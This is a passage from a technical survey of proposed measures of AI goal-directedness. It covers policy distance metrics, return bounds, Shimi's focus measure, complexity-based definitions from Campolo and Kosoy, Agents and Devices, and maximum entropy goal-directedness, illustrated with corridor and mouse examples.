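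Here is what the various distances give for the corridor, starting at s1:

| Distance | s10 policy and s11 policy | s10 policy and altered policy |
|---|---|---|
| Hamming (share of states) | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Total variation in the worst state | 1 | 1 |
| KL, averaged over all states | infinite | infinite |
| Jensen–Shannon, averaged over all states | 0.007 | 0.62 |
| Total variation, weighted by the s10 policy's visits | 0.10 | 0 |
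| KL, weighted by the s10 policy's visits | infinite | 0 |
| Total variation between state–action visits | 0.18 | 0 |

Weighting states by visits fixes the ranking, but changing how one compares actions within a state doesn't, as the Jensen–Shannon row shows. Weighting by visits also makes the length of the corridor irrelevant, since adding states that neither policy enters doesn't change the distance.

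Visit weights have drawbacks too. They require an environment and a starting point, neither of which is part of a policy. They also depend on which policy's visits one uses. With the s11 policy's visits, the distance of 0.10 becomes 1/11, or about 0.09. Finally, they ignore what the system would do in unfamiliar places, which is what people who worry about AI systems want to know.

In *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, Kakade and Langford (2002) pointed out a related problem in policy improvement. The return from a given starting point is insensitive to improvements in unlikely states, even when a near-optimal policy needs those improvements. They proposed restarting the system from a more uniform spread of states. If we start the corridor from a random state, the s10 policy still earns 0.10 per step in the long run. The altered policy earns that only from the first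 ten states and nothing from the other 90, so its average falls to 0.01.

*RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) combines visit weights with a finer comparison of actions. The benchmark gives language models recordings of hidden programs playing five games, such as poker and a snake game, and has them write programs that behave the same way. Each copy is scored by running the hidden program in new games and averaging, over all steps, the difference between its action and the one the copy would have taken in the same state. Betting 90 chips instead of 100 counts as a small difference, while folding counts as a large one. A measure based only on whether the actions were identical would treat both as equally wrong.

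Across 75 hidden programs, twelve models closed between 34% and 72% of the distance between a simple starter program and the target. The score depends on running the programs, so it avoids the source-code comparison that worried Flint. Rahmani and colleagues had to leave out CoreWar, one of the available games, because its actions did not allow a suitable measure of distance. Their score also covers only the states that the target reaches in the test games, so a copy could match the target perfectly there and still differ from it in other states, much like the altered policy with its 90 changed states.

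### How much return a given distance can cost

Visit weights are preferable mathematically because if two policies are close when measured with them, their returns must also be close, whatever the goal.

Write J(π) for the expected discounted return of a policy π, and Q^π(s, a) for the return from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. The *advantage* A^π(s, a) is how much better this is than following π from the start. Kakade and Langford proved that for any two policies π and π′,

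J(π′) − J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) · E[A^π(s, a)],

where s comes from the visit weights of π′ and a from π′ itself. So the difference in return is the average advantage of the actions that π′ takes, in the states that π′ visits, times the effective number of steps, 1/(1 − γ).

To get a bound from this, swap the two policies. The advantage of π over π′ in a state s is the sum, over the actions, of (π(a|s) − π′(a|s)) · Q^π′(s, a). With Shimi's rewards of 0 and 1, every Q lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). The sum is therefore at most the total variation distance in s times 1/(1 − γ), which gives

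|J(π) − J(π′)| ≤ 1/(1 − γ)² · Σ d^π(s) · TV(π(·|s), π′(·|s)),

with the sum now running over the states. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) is there because the system can make a mistake at every step, and the other because each mistake can spoil all the steps after it.

In the corridor with γ = 0.9, s10 has a visit weight of 0.059 under the s10 policy, so the bound allows the two policies' returns on {s11} to differ by up to 5.9. The actual difference is 0.51. The bound is loose because it allows for one wrong action to reduce the return by 10, the largest possible return. Turning back at s10 reduces it by only 0.85, because a system that then followed the s11 policy would still reach s11, a little later.

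Other environments come much closer to the bound. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2020) uses one with a starting state and two states that the system can never leave. Suppose one of these two gives a reward of 1 per step and the other gives none, and an imitator moves to the wrong one with probability 0.1. With γ = 0.9, the starting state has weight 0.1, so the weighted distance is 0.01 and the bound on the loss is 1. The actual loss is 0.9. The factor 1/(1 − γ)² is therefore unavoidable in the worst case, as Xu and colleagues concluded.

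The bound ensures that policies at a small weighted distance have similar returns on every goal, but similar returns don't imply a small distance. A small Hamming distance doesn't ensure similar returns, because the few states in which two policies differ may be the ones where the system spends its time.

Most of the published bounds have a slightly different purpose. A training algorithm can use data from its current policy π to estimate how well a new policy π′ will do, by averaging the advantages of the new policy's actions over the states that π visits. But π′ will visit other states, and the bounds limit the error this causes. Kakade and Langford proved one for mixtures, which follow π with probability 1 − α at each step and another policy with probability α. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) extended it to any pair of stochastic policies. *Constrained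 Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) replaced the distance in the worst state with an average over visited states.

| Work | Measure of difference | What it limits | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kakade and Langford | mixing probability α | error of the estimate | 2γε/(1 − γ)² · α² |
| Schulman and colleagues | total variation α in the worst state | error of the estimate | 4γε/(1 − γ)² · α² |
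| Achiam and colleagues | visit-weighted total variation D | error of the estimate | 2γε/(1 − γ)² · D |
| Xu and colleagues | visit-weighted KL divergence K | loss of return | 2√2 · R/(1 − γ)² · √K |

R is the largest possible size of a reward, and ε is the size of the largest advantage, though its exact definition varies. Schulman and colleagues take the largest advantage of any single action in any state. Kakade and Langford first average the advantage over the actions of the policy they mix in, and Achiam and colleagues average it over those of the new policy. The entry for Kakade and Langford is the simplified form that Schulman and colleagues use. The original bound is slightly stronger because it has 1 − γ(1 − α) in place of one of the factors 1 − γ. Kakade and Langford also multiply all their returns by 1 − γ, but this scales both sides equally, so it doesn't affect the constants.

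Xu and colleagues' constant is twice as large as it needs to be. *Pinsker's inequality*, which Achiam and colleagues use for the same purpose, bounds total variation by the square root of half the KL divergence. Substituting this into the derivation above, with rewards between −R and R, gives √2 instead of 2√2. Any bound that uses KL is useless for the corridor's s10 and s11 policies, because the KL divergence between them is infinite.

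Schulman and colleagues found the worst-state distance impractical to control because it imposes a separate condition on every state. They instead used the average distance over visited states, which performed about as well in their experiments. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) still starts from the worst-state bound to unify several algorithms for training language models.

These bounds become much weaker as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.99 the bound for the corridor is about 955, although no policy can have a return above 100. *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs* (2021) criticizes the results by Schulman, Achiam and their colleagues for this, and derives bounds that turn smoothly into a bound on reward per step as γ approaches 1. For reward per step, *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) gives a bound that depends on how quickly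 the system settles into its long-run pattern of visits, instead of on the discount factor. If the system settles slowly, a small change in the policy can greatly alter where it spends its time.

This effect can be large at the far end of the corridor. For the goal {s100}, the best policy always goes forward and earns 1 per step in the long run. Suppose another system goes back to s1 with probability 0.01 at each step and otherwise goes forward. Its total variation distance from the best policy is 0.01 in every state, and therefore under any choice of weights. To be at s100, it must have gone forward in each of the last 99 steps, which has probability 0.99⁹⁹, so it earns only about 0.37 per step.

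A distance between policies gives this system a nearly perfect score, whereas a score based on return would be much lower. That difference is a problem for someone training a policy, but the high score is right for focus because the system is plainly heading for s100, even though it keeps slipping. Similarly, AlphaGo is plainly trying to win, even though it keeps losing to AlphaZero.

A distance between state–action visit distributions follows return more closely. Xu and colleagues show that this distance bounds the loss of return with only one factor of 1/(1 − γ). In the corridor, the visit distributions of the s10 and s11 policies are 2/11 apart, which is twice the 1/11 difference in their reward per step on {s11}. But the more closely a distance follows return, the more it measures success, which Shimi wanted to leave out.

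### The bitter fruit

Shah agreed that a goal-directed system need not be fully competent, but he objected to using reinforcement learning to decide what counts as pursuing a goal. He regarded generalisation, or coping with unfamiliar situations, as a key feature of goal-directedness, and he thought the policies reinforcement learning produced at the time were terrible at it.

Shimi had suggested restricting the reference set to a single algorithm, SARSA. Its basic version keeps a table with an estimated value for each action in each state, and when the learner visits a state, it updates only that state's entries. As Shah explained, experience in one state then doesn't affect what the policy does in any other. To generalise, the learner would need to estimate values from features that states share, for example with a neural network.

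Shimi had also considered requiring the learner to update every state at least once, so that an untrained policy wouldn't count. Shah replied that this would penalise realistic systems for not knowing what they had no way of knowing. Suppose someone who wants to eat sweet things tries a new fruit and finds it very bitter. A policy that has already learned about every state would know that the fruit is bitter and leave it alone. The person would therefore look less focused on sweet things, even though tasting an unknown fruit is a sensible way to find them.

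Shimi accepted much of this. He called the fruit example "spot on" and said that focus was meant to capture only one aspect of goal-directedness. He hoped that including *model-based* methods, which learn how the environment works and use that knowledge to plan, would bring in some generalisation. Shah doubted that one could include all possible methods without also admitting pathological ones, and Shimi began to wonder whether reinforcement learning was the right tool. He still believed that focus could be measured separately from competence.

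His other defence was that the fruit eater could still have very good focus as long as such mistakes were rare. That is correct if the distance counts disagreements. If one decision in a hundred involves an unknown fruit, the distance is only 0.01. But the s10 policy looks focused on s11 for the same reason. Counting disagreements ignores their consequences, so a rare action that shows the system is pursuing a different goal adds as little to the distance as a rare mistake does.

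### Larger goals and other environments

Joe Collman was concerned about goals of the form "do A or B". He thought a system focused on fetching him bananas shouldn't count as maximally focused on "fetch me bananas or beat me at chess". More generally, he noted that any system will have maximal focus on many goals at once, and he preferred to say that its actions are *consistent* with maximal focus on them. Shimi didn't mind either wording.

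A version of the banana problem arises in the corridor. For the goal {s10, s60}, the best policy from s1 is to loop through s10 and ignore s60, which is too far away to be worth reaching. The s10 policy does the same, so nobody could tell from a run starting at s1 whether the system's goal is s10 alone or either state.

Collman's solution was to define a goal as a function that picks out a set of states in every environment, and to score the system in the environment where its policy is furthest from the reference set. One of his example environments has no bananas but has a chessboard on which one move wins the game. Someone who wanted either bananas or a win would make the move, but a system that cares only about bananas might not. In the corridor, changing the starting point is enough to show this kind of difference. From s55, a system with the goal {s10, s60} should walk the five steps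 to s60, but the s10 policy goes back to s1.

Using the worst case would also help with goals that are too easy to satisfy. In some environments the learner never reaches the goal during training, so it learns nothing from the reward and training might produce almost any policy. In the corridor, a learner that picks actions at random needs about 2,000 steps on average to first reach s11, and about 10³⁰ to first reach s100. When the system is scored by its worst case across many environments, a single one where training fails can't give it maximal focus.

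Shimi liked the idea but didn't see how it solved the problem of "A or B". He said that if one goal contains another, focus on the larger goal is always at least as high as on the smaller. So he preferred to correct for a goal's *triviality* by weighting each goal in inverse proportion to its size. The goal that consists of all states is completely trivial, since every policy is optimal for it and therefore has maximal focus on it.

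That extreme case is correct, but the general claim is false, at least if the reference set contains only optimal policies. The s10 policy is optimal for {s10}, so its distance from that reference set is zero. The best policy for the larger goal {s10, s11} goes on to s11 before turning back, because this earns 2/11 per step instead of 1/10. The s10 policy's Hamming distance from that policy is 0.01, so the s10 policy has less focus on the larger goal than on {s10}.

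When the reference set includes half-trained policies, Shimi's claim would hold if training on the larger goal could produce every policy that training on the smaller one can. He didn't argue that it can, and the answer probably depends on the learning algorithm. So his reason for doubting Collman's proposal is weaker than it looked. His correction for size favours {s10} over {s10, s60}, but it can't favour either {s10} or {s11} over the other, because they are equally large.

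Using the worst case also has a drawback, because a single environment can decide the score. A system that pursues its goal everywhere except in one strange situation gets the same score as one that behaves that badly everywhere. Somebody also has to choose which environments to include. Shimi, replying to Campolo, admitted that his post hadn't mentioned the environment's influence, and asked what should happen when the environment is uncertain.

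In the corridor, taking the worst case over starting points puts the altered policy far from the s10 policy, but it still leaves the s10 policy close to the s11 policy. With γ = 0.9 and weights from the system's own visits, the altered policy is at distance 1 from the s10 policy, because a system that starts at s50 never does what the s10 policy would do. The s10 policy is only 0.15 from the s11 policy, even from the worst starting point, s10 itself. Nine out of ten of its actions are also steps on the way to s11, and any distance that counts actions will treat those as agreement.

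## How to keep every policy from counting as goal-directed

Focus is useless if its reference set grows to include every policy. The same problem arises if any goal is allowed, because for any policy one can invent a goal that it pursues perfectly. Both problems arise easily. Most proposed remedies involve favoring simple goals over complicated ones, but simplicity is hard to measure.

### Four ways to count everything

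The easiest way to make every policy count as goal-directed, as Shimi himself noticed, is to choose a learning algorithm's starting policy freely and stop after zero steps of training. The algorithm then outputs the policy it started with, so all 2¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies in Campolo's 100-state corridor belong to the reference set for {s11}, including "always go back", which never leaves s1.

Longer training doesn't help if one can also choose the algorithm. Shah's example was a method that outputs a specific policy for one goal and does ordinary reinforcement learning for all others:

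```
def train(goal):
    if goal == {"s11"}:
        return always_go_back
    return ordinary_learning(goal)
```

Nobody would call this learning, but a definition that includes every reinforcement learning method needs a rule to exclude it, and Shah expected such a rule to be hard to write. The method could even train normally for a million steps and then discard the result.

One can also leave the learning algorithm alone and tailor the reward. For any policy π, the reward can be 1 whenever a system does what π would have done after the same history, and 0 otherwise. No policy can then get a higher total than π. For the recycling robot, "search when high, wait when low" is a mediocre way to collect cans. With a reward of 1 for exactly those actions, this policy gets a total of 10 from a high battery (with γ = 0.9), the largest possible, while the best can-collecting policy gets only 6.9.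 *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* extends the point to every object in the universe, since each one maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to its actual effects and 0 to everything else.

Shah used this construction against an argument from coherence theorems. Roughly, these theorems show that an agent whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Shah argued that this can't establish that the agent has a goal, because every policy maximises something. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, disagreed with him about what advanced AI will tend to become. Whichever of them is right, a measure has to score policies as they are, so it needs some way to exclude the contrived reward.

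Shimi defines goals as sets of states, which helps rule out the contrived reward because that reward is given for actions. But if the state includes a record of past actions, "all states that a system reaches by acting as π would" is also a set of states, so it counts as a goal.

Finally, there is the goal that consists of all states, which every policy achieves all the time.

### Minimum training and difficult goals

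Shimi's condition that the learner update every state at least once would exclude untrained policies. Collman raised a separate objection from Shah's problem with the bitter fruit, arguing that the condition was either too strict or too lax. A Go program that stores its values in a table would have to visit every position, and by then it would be extremely capable. In a program that estimates values with a neural network, one update can change the estimates for nearly all positions, so the condition would exclude almost nothing. Shimi said he was no longer convinced by the condition and had no decent alternative.

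In a later post, *Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness*, he instead required the trained policy to beat a random one by some factor, though he didn't know how large the factor should be. The corridor shows why the factor is hard to choose. Suppose a system follows the s10 policy, except that at s10 it goes forward one time in a hundred. It takes 1,000 steps on average to reach s11, about half the 2,000 or so that a random policy takes, even though it nearly always turns back one step short of the goal. A factor much higher than two would exclude this system, but also some of the clumsy learners that focus was supposed to include.

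For goals that are too easy, Shimi had proposed a weight that depends on the size of the goal, but size is a poor guide to difficulty. The goals {s1} and {s100} contain one state each, yet a random policy returns to s1 every few steps and almost never reaches s100. The later post measures difficulty by how long a random policy takes to have at least a certain probability of being in a goal state. The probability of *ever* reaching the goal wouldn't work, because in the corridor it is 1 for every state. The later post's measure also depends on an arbitrary number, the probability threshold. With a threshold of 1%, a random policy that starts at s1 passes it for {s7} after six steps but never for {s8}.

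None of this rules out the contrived reward. A random policy almost never matches another policy's actions for long, so "act exactly as π would" counts as a difficult goal. The goal is suspicious because one can't state it without describing the whole policy.

### Goals as short descriptions

Campolo (2020), in *Goals and short descriptions*, made this precise with *Kolmogorov complexity*, written K, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. A deterministic policy for the corridor is a list of 100 choices, one bit for each state. There are 2¹⁰⁰ such lists but fewer than 2⁸⁰ programs shorter than 80 bits, so fewer than one policy in a million has a program that short. Most lookup tables therefore have no description much shorter than the table itself, and they need a new entry for each state added to the environment.

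When a policy is trained on a simple reward, its goal can be a compressed description of its behaviour. Campolo's example is a maze in which every square except the exit carries the same small penalty. The reward procedure only has to identify the exit in a description of the maze, so the same procedure works in a larger maze. "It wants to get out" therefore summarises what the system does in many mazes. The contrived reward for a typical lookup table is about as long as the table itself, so it doesn't compress the description.

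A policy's Kolmogorov complexity doesn't depend on how the policy is implemented. A commenter asked Campolo to imagine a chess program with 100 bytes of code to recognise checkmate, 50,000 bytes of training code and a trained network of a billion bytes. The training code can regenerate the network, so the policy's complexity is at most about 50,000 bytes, however long training takes. The commenter had been thinking about the algorithm the system runs while it plays, which is part of its internals.

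Shah objected that a short description isn't enough for goal-directedness, giving the extremely simple policy "always choose action A" as a counterexample. Campolo agreed, mainly because such an agent does nothing to make sure it can still choose A if something goes wrong. Another commenter tentatively suggested excluding goals that concern only the agent's own output, and Campolo found this distinction useful here. But "always go forward" is also the best policy for {s100} in the corridor, so we can't tell from the policy in this one environment whether the system's goal is to reach s100. We would have to change the environment, for example by swapping the effects of the two actions, and see whether the system adapts.

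Description length is also a poor measure of how strongly a system pursues its goal. An agent that pursues a simple goal nine times in ten, and otherwise waits for human instructions, has almost the same description length as one that always pursues it.

Shimi's later post combines a complexity condition with separate measures of success. A goal must have lower Kolmogorov complexity than the system, which excludes goals that simulate the system and list wherever it ends up. Each remaining goal then gets four numbers:

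- its complexity
- *generalisation*, which is how often the system reaches the goal across environments, corrected for difficulty
- *efficiency*, which compares the number of steps it takes with the number an optimal policy would take
- *explainability*, which is how well a policy trained on the goal accounts for the system's actions

A commenter objected that these formulas were only proxies for the intuitions behind them. For example, adding a constant to the value of every action leaves an agent's preferences unchanged but changes the explainability score. If the best action is worth 10 and the system picks one worth 9, it falls short by 10%. Adding 90 to both values reduces the shortfall to 1%. Shimi came to agree that many formulas could meet his requirements, so he couldn't present one of them as the solution.

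### Comparing a goal with a mechanism

Shimi's post also compares each goal with a simple mechanical model of the system. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, had already based a whole measure on this kind of comparison. They describe a system either as a *device*, which maps inputs directly to outputs, or as an *agent*, which chooses outputs to maximise some utility function. Each description starts with a probability of one half, and the observer updates on the system's actions:

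P(agent) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device),

where M is the average probability that descriptions of each kind gave to the observed actions. A goal has to earn its place by predicting better than a mechanism does. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network, which picks moves without searching, is easier to describe as an agent. It is a purely reactive system, but the mechanical description is a huge list of weights and the goal is simply to win at Go.

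Orseau and colleagues tested the idea in a small grid world with four coloured balloons. A device reacts only to its last move and whatever is in front of it, so there are 24 possible situations and about 10¹⁴ deterministic devices. An agent has the goal of reaching one of the four balloons and, apart from occasional errors, takes one of the best available actions. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the probability that each kind of description assigned to the actions, so lower is better.

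| Behaviour | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The difference of 6.9 in the second row means those actions were about 940 times more probable under the agent description. In the third row, a system that takes nearly twice as long as necessary still counts as an agent, which is encouraging for Shimi's project.

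The results depend heavily on which agents and devices one allows. The score of 30.3 for switching balloons assumes that agents may change their goal. If they may not, it rises to 92.1 and the same behaviour looks like a device. "Avoid walls" wasn't among the four goals, and adding it might have improved the agent's score in the fourth row. For random movement, the method gives a 92% probability that the system is a device, but guessing uniformly among the four moves would have scored 138.6, which is better than either description. The method only compares the two descriptions with each other, so it can favour one even when both predict worse than guessing.

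In principle, one could use the *Solomonoff prior* instead of choosing a list by hand. It includes every computable description and gives one of ℓ bits the weight 2^−ℓ. But the devices then include an interpreter that can read any goal and plan for it. Describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of this interpreter, so the agent description can never be favored by more than a fixed amount. The *speed prior* would also penalize devices for computing time, but the framework doesn't penalize agents for the time they spend planning. Orseau and colleagues warn that everything may then look like an agent. They suggest compensating by, for example, giving a goal of ℓ bits the weight 2^−2ℓ, though they don't derive the factor of two.

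### Policies that are expensive to match

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, proposed a different use of complexity, partly in response to correspondence with Shimi. She asks how complex any policy would have to be to do as well as the system does. Her definition uses a utility function U, a prior ζ that represents beliefs about the environment, a complexity measure C, and a universal prior ζ₀ that gives simpler environments more weight.

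A policy π has *goal-directed intelligence* of at least g if there are some ζ and U such that, for every policy π′,

if E_ζπ′[U] ≥ E_ζπ[U], then C(π′) ≥ D_KL(ζ₀‖ζ) + C(U) + g.

E_ζπ[U] is the expected utility of following π, given the beliefs ζ. The divergence D_KL(ζ₀‖ζ) measures the complexity of those beliefs. In words, every policy that does at least as well as π must be at least g more complex than the goal and the beliefs together.

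Suppose that a chess program's utility function for winning takes 1,000 bits to describe and its beliefs, which include the rules, take 9,000. If every policy that wins as often takes at least 400,000 bits, then g is at least 400,000 − 10,000 = 390,000.

The contrived reward U_π, which pays for exactly the actions π takes, fails this test:

1. π does as well as itself, so the condition has to hold for π′ = π. This gives C(π) ≥ D_KL(ζ₀‖ζ) + C(U_π) + g.
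2. A program for U_π can easily be turned into a program for π. In each situation, it tries out the actions and takes the one that pays. So C(π) ≤ C(U_π) + c, where c is the small cost of this loop.
3. Putting the two together, g ≤ c − D_KL(ζ₀‖ζ), which is at most c.

So g is close to zero. Encoding the policy in the agent's beliefs doesn't raise it either. If the agent believes that any action π wouldn't take leads to disaster, its prior has to describe π, and the divergence becomes large. A commenter objected that the contrived reward adds only a minimal overhead to the policy. Kosoy replied that even this is far too much, because the overhead should be substantially negative, meaning that the goal must be much simpler to describe than the policy.

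Step 1 holds for any utility function, so g can never exceed C(π). "Always choose A" is therefore too simple to score highly. The s10 policy also gets a low score, although it reaches s10 as often as possible, because Kosoy is measuring intelligence used in pursuit of a goal, and getting through a corridor doesn't require much intelligence.

The measure therefore depends on competence again. For a fixed goal and prior, a better result leaves fewer policies that do as well, so the highest prior probability among them can only fall or stay the same. A chess player who loses every game does no better than a policy that always resigns, so g for the goal of winning is close to zero however hard the player tries. Shimi designed focus to avoid this dependence on competence.

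### Simple goals and irrational agents

A measure that allows for incompetence faces a more general difficulty. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns rewards into a policy and contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. They assume that the observer already knows the complete policy π and has to find the right pair (p, R) with p(R) = π.

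Without further assumptions R could be anything, since there is always a planner that ignores the reward and outputs π. Preferring the simplest pair seems like the obvious solution. But Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, in any reasonable programming language, three absurd pairs are within a small constant of the simplest:

- a planner that always outputs π, with a reward of zero everywhere
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for each action π takes
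- a planner that takes the action with the *lowest* immediate reward, with the negative of that reward

For any pair that fits, running the planner on the reward gives π, and a few more lines of code turn π into any of the absurd pairs. This proves that none of the absurd pairs can be much more complex than the simplest pair that fits. The planner that always outputs π serves the same purpose as Shah's contrived learning algorithm, and the second pair contains the contrived reward.

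We can't even use simplicity to tell a goal from its opposite. If we change the sign of every reward in the recycling robot's search program and replace "max" with "min" where the program chooses between actions, the robot acts exactly as before. The new program is hardly any longer, but it describes an agent that wants to avoid collecting cans and is as bad as possible at doing so.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without a proof, that the pair a sensible person would choose to describe a human is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. It would have to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. Penalizing computing time doesn't remove the problem. Limiting the complexity of only the reward or only the planner doesn't remove it either, because the absurd pairs have nearly all their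 complexity in the other half.

Kosoy saw her approach as opposed to Armstrong's claim that one can't deduce preferences from behaviour alone. Her definition does reject the reversed goal. The robot's policy is the worst possible one for avoiding cans, so every policy does at least as well, including the simplest, and g can't be large. The definition separates the two goals by counting only success, rather than by simplicity. That amounts to assuming that agents are good at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative* and argue that observation can't supply them. People often agree about what others want, so they must share some of these assumptions.

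Assuming competence is reasonable for a strong chess program, but much less so for a beginner or a person with systematic biases. Focus is instead based on the assumption that pursuing a goal looks like what reinforcement learning produces. This leaves more room for a goal-directed policy to fail, but someone has to choose the learning algorithm.

Looking at an agent's internals might help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls a bet against Bob at poker. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and think he has the better hand because he is playing so confidently. The two goals are exact opposites here, but both lead her to call. If Alice were a program, her code could show whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, provided its variables mean what their names suggest.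 If she were human, one could also watch what she does when she knows Bob's hand, but interpreting that already relies on normative assumptions.

### The cost of measuring simplicity

No algorithm computes Kolmogorov complexity in general. Shimi had told Flint that focus compares behaviour, and that uncomputability would become a problem when comparing internal structure. But uncomputability is also a problem for a behavioural measure that has to check that a goal is simpler than a policy. Shimi accepted this in his later post because he wanted to work out what to look for before worrying about how to compute it.

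Finding a short program for a policy shows that the policy's complexity is at most that program's length, but failing to find one doesn't show that none exists. This makes a high g in Kosoy's measure harder to establish than a low one. For a given goal and prior, one simple policy that does as well as the policy being measured is enough to show that g is low, whereas a high g requires that no such policy exists.

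In their grid world, Orseau and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing the candidates by hand. MacDermott and colleagues avoid it by measuring how much better a goal predicts a system's actions than uniform guessing does.

Kosoy's definition has two versions, one of which uses Kolmogorov complexity for C. She first thought that description length alone could never work, because "the best policy for U and ζ" is a short description once U and ζ are given, so no optimal policy could be much more complex than its goal and beliefs. She later noticed an exception when ζ₀ is the Solomonoff prior, which is uncomputable, so there may be no program that can plan with it. In this version, a policy with infinite g must also be uncomputable.

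The other version counts resources. It represents policies and utility functions as finite machines, and C adds up the length of the program that builds the machine and the time and memory needed to build and run it. For a trained system, these correspond roughly to the resources used in training and use. C uses the logarithm of each time, so that a brute-force search over n bits adds about as much to C as writing the n bits into the program. Planning now adds to C, and a goal that is easy to state can still take many resources to achieve.

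Counting time also removes one source of uncomputability, because any program can be stopped as soon as it exceeds the budget. But the search is still enormous. If C is just the program's length plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time, running every program whose C is at most 100 bits takes about 10³² steps, or four million years at 10¹⁸ steps per second. Evaluating how well each resulting policy does takes additional time. Kosoy listed the computational complexity of evaluating g among the open problems.

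## Measures that compare a policy with random and with goal-seeking behaviour

MacDermott and colleagues proposed *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), which fixes the goal in advance and so does not need to measure simplicity. A policy scores highly if it is far from random behaviour and close to what a system pursuing that goal would do.

### Soft-optimal policies

Predicting behaviour from a goal requires a model of how a system with that goal would act. MacDermott and colleagues use a family of *soft-optimal policies*, which choose better actions with higher probability, because an optimal policy would fit only perfect agents. The *rationality parameter* β sets how much more probable the better actions are.

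Take an MDP that lasts n steps and has a utility Uₜ at each step that depends on the state. The value of action a in state s is

Qₜ(s, a) = E[ Uₜ + (1/β) log Σ exp(β Qₜ₊₁(s′, a′)) ],

where s′ is the next state and the sum runs over the next actions a′. At the last step, only the utility remains. The policy is then

π_β(a|s) = exp(β Qₜ(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Qₜ(s, a′)).

At β = 0 the policy chooses actions uniformly at random, and as β grows it approaches an optimal policy. With a negative β it is more likely to choose worse actions than better ones.

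Other families of policies also range from random to optimal. This one is used because the soft-optimal policy is the most random of all policies with the same expected utility, so using it assumes nothing about the system except how well it does. MacDermott and colleagues prove that an MDP has exactly one such policy for each achievable expected utility.

MEG is how much better the best-fitting soft-optimal policy predicts the system's actions than uniform guessing does:

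MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[ Σₜ ( log π_β(aₜ|sₜ) − log(1/|A|) ) ].

Here |A| is the number of actions, and the expectation is over the states and actions that the system produces. The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit.

### A distance with a baseline

The definition does not mention a distance, but it contains two. In a single state, the expected improvement over uniform guessing is

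Σ π(a) log π_β(a) + log |A|.

Adding and subtracting Σ π(a) log π(a) splits this into

Σ π(a) log( π(a) / (1/|A|) ) − Σ π(a) log( π(a) / π_β(a) ).

The first sum is the KL divergence from π to the uniform policy, and the second is the KL divergence from π to the soft-optimal policy. Write D for the KL divergence added up over the steps of a run, in the states that π visits. Then

MEG_U(π) = D(π‖uniform) − min_β D(π‖π_β).

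MEG is a behavioural distance with a baseline. Its reference set consists of soft-optimal policies, whereas focus uses policies that training could produce. The KL divergence between the corridor's s10 and s11 policies was infinite. MEG avoids this because a soft-optimal policy with a finite β gives every action some probability.

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate MEG with a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and then moves left or right. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it −1. If the mouse heads for the cheese with probability 0.8, the best fit is β = log 2, which gives the same probability because 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8. The expected log-probability of the mouse's move is −0.50 under this policy and −0.69 under uniform guessing, so MEG is 0.19 nats. A mouse that always heads for the cheese gets 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

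Three more mice show what the two distances do:

| Mouse | Distance from uniform | Distance from nearest soft-optimal policy | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads for the cheese | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Heads for the cheese with probability 0.8 | 0.193 | 0 | 0.193 |
| Always gets cheese on the left, and cheese on the right with probability 0.6 | 0.357 | 0.164 | 0.193 |
| Always goes right | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
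| Heads away from the cheese with probability 0.8 | 0.193 | 0 | 0.193 |

The mouse that always goes right is perfectly predictable, but not from the cheese. The baseline gives it no credit for that.

### MEG and success

The second and third mice behave differently but have the same score. They also get the cheese equally often, and this is no coincidence. Write Lₜ(s) for the logarithm of the sum in the denominator of π_β, so that log π_β(aₜ|sₜ) = β Qₜ(sₜ, aₜ) − Lₜ(sₜ). By the definition of Q, the term β Qₜ equals β Uₜ plus the expected value of Lₜ₊₁. When we add these up over a run, every L except the first cancels:

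E_π[ Σₜ log π_β(aₜ|sₜ) ] = β E_π[U] − E[L₁(s₁)].

The last term depends on β but not on the system, so the policy affects MEG only through its expected utility. For a fixed goal and environment, MEG ranks better-than-random policies by their expected utility.

This solves Campolo's problem with the corridor. Over a run of 100 steps from s1, the s10 policy scores 68.6 nats on the goal {s10}, almost the maximum of 69.3. It scores 0.045 nats on {s11}, which it always stops one step short of. A random policy also fails to reach s11 in about 96% of runs of this length, so the s10 policy's failure to reach it is hardly evidence of anything.

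However, MEG doesn't separate trying from succeeding, which Shimi wanted to do. The system that heads for s100 but keeps slipping back to the start spends only 37% of its time at s100. In a very long run, a policy could match that by staying at s100 for the same share of the time and acting at random for the rest. MEG gives the system only about 0.26 nats per step out of a possible 0.69, which is also 37%. If AlphaGo always lost to AlphaZero, its score for the goal of winning those games would be close to zero, like that of a player who moves at random.

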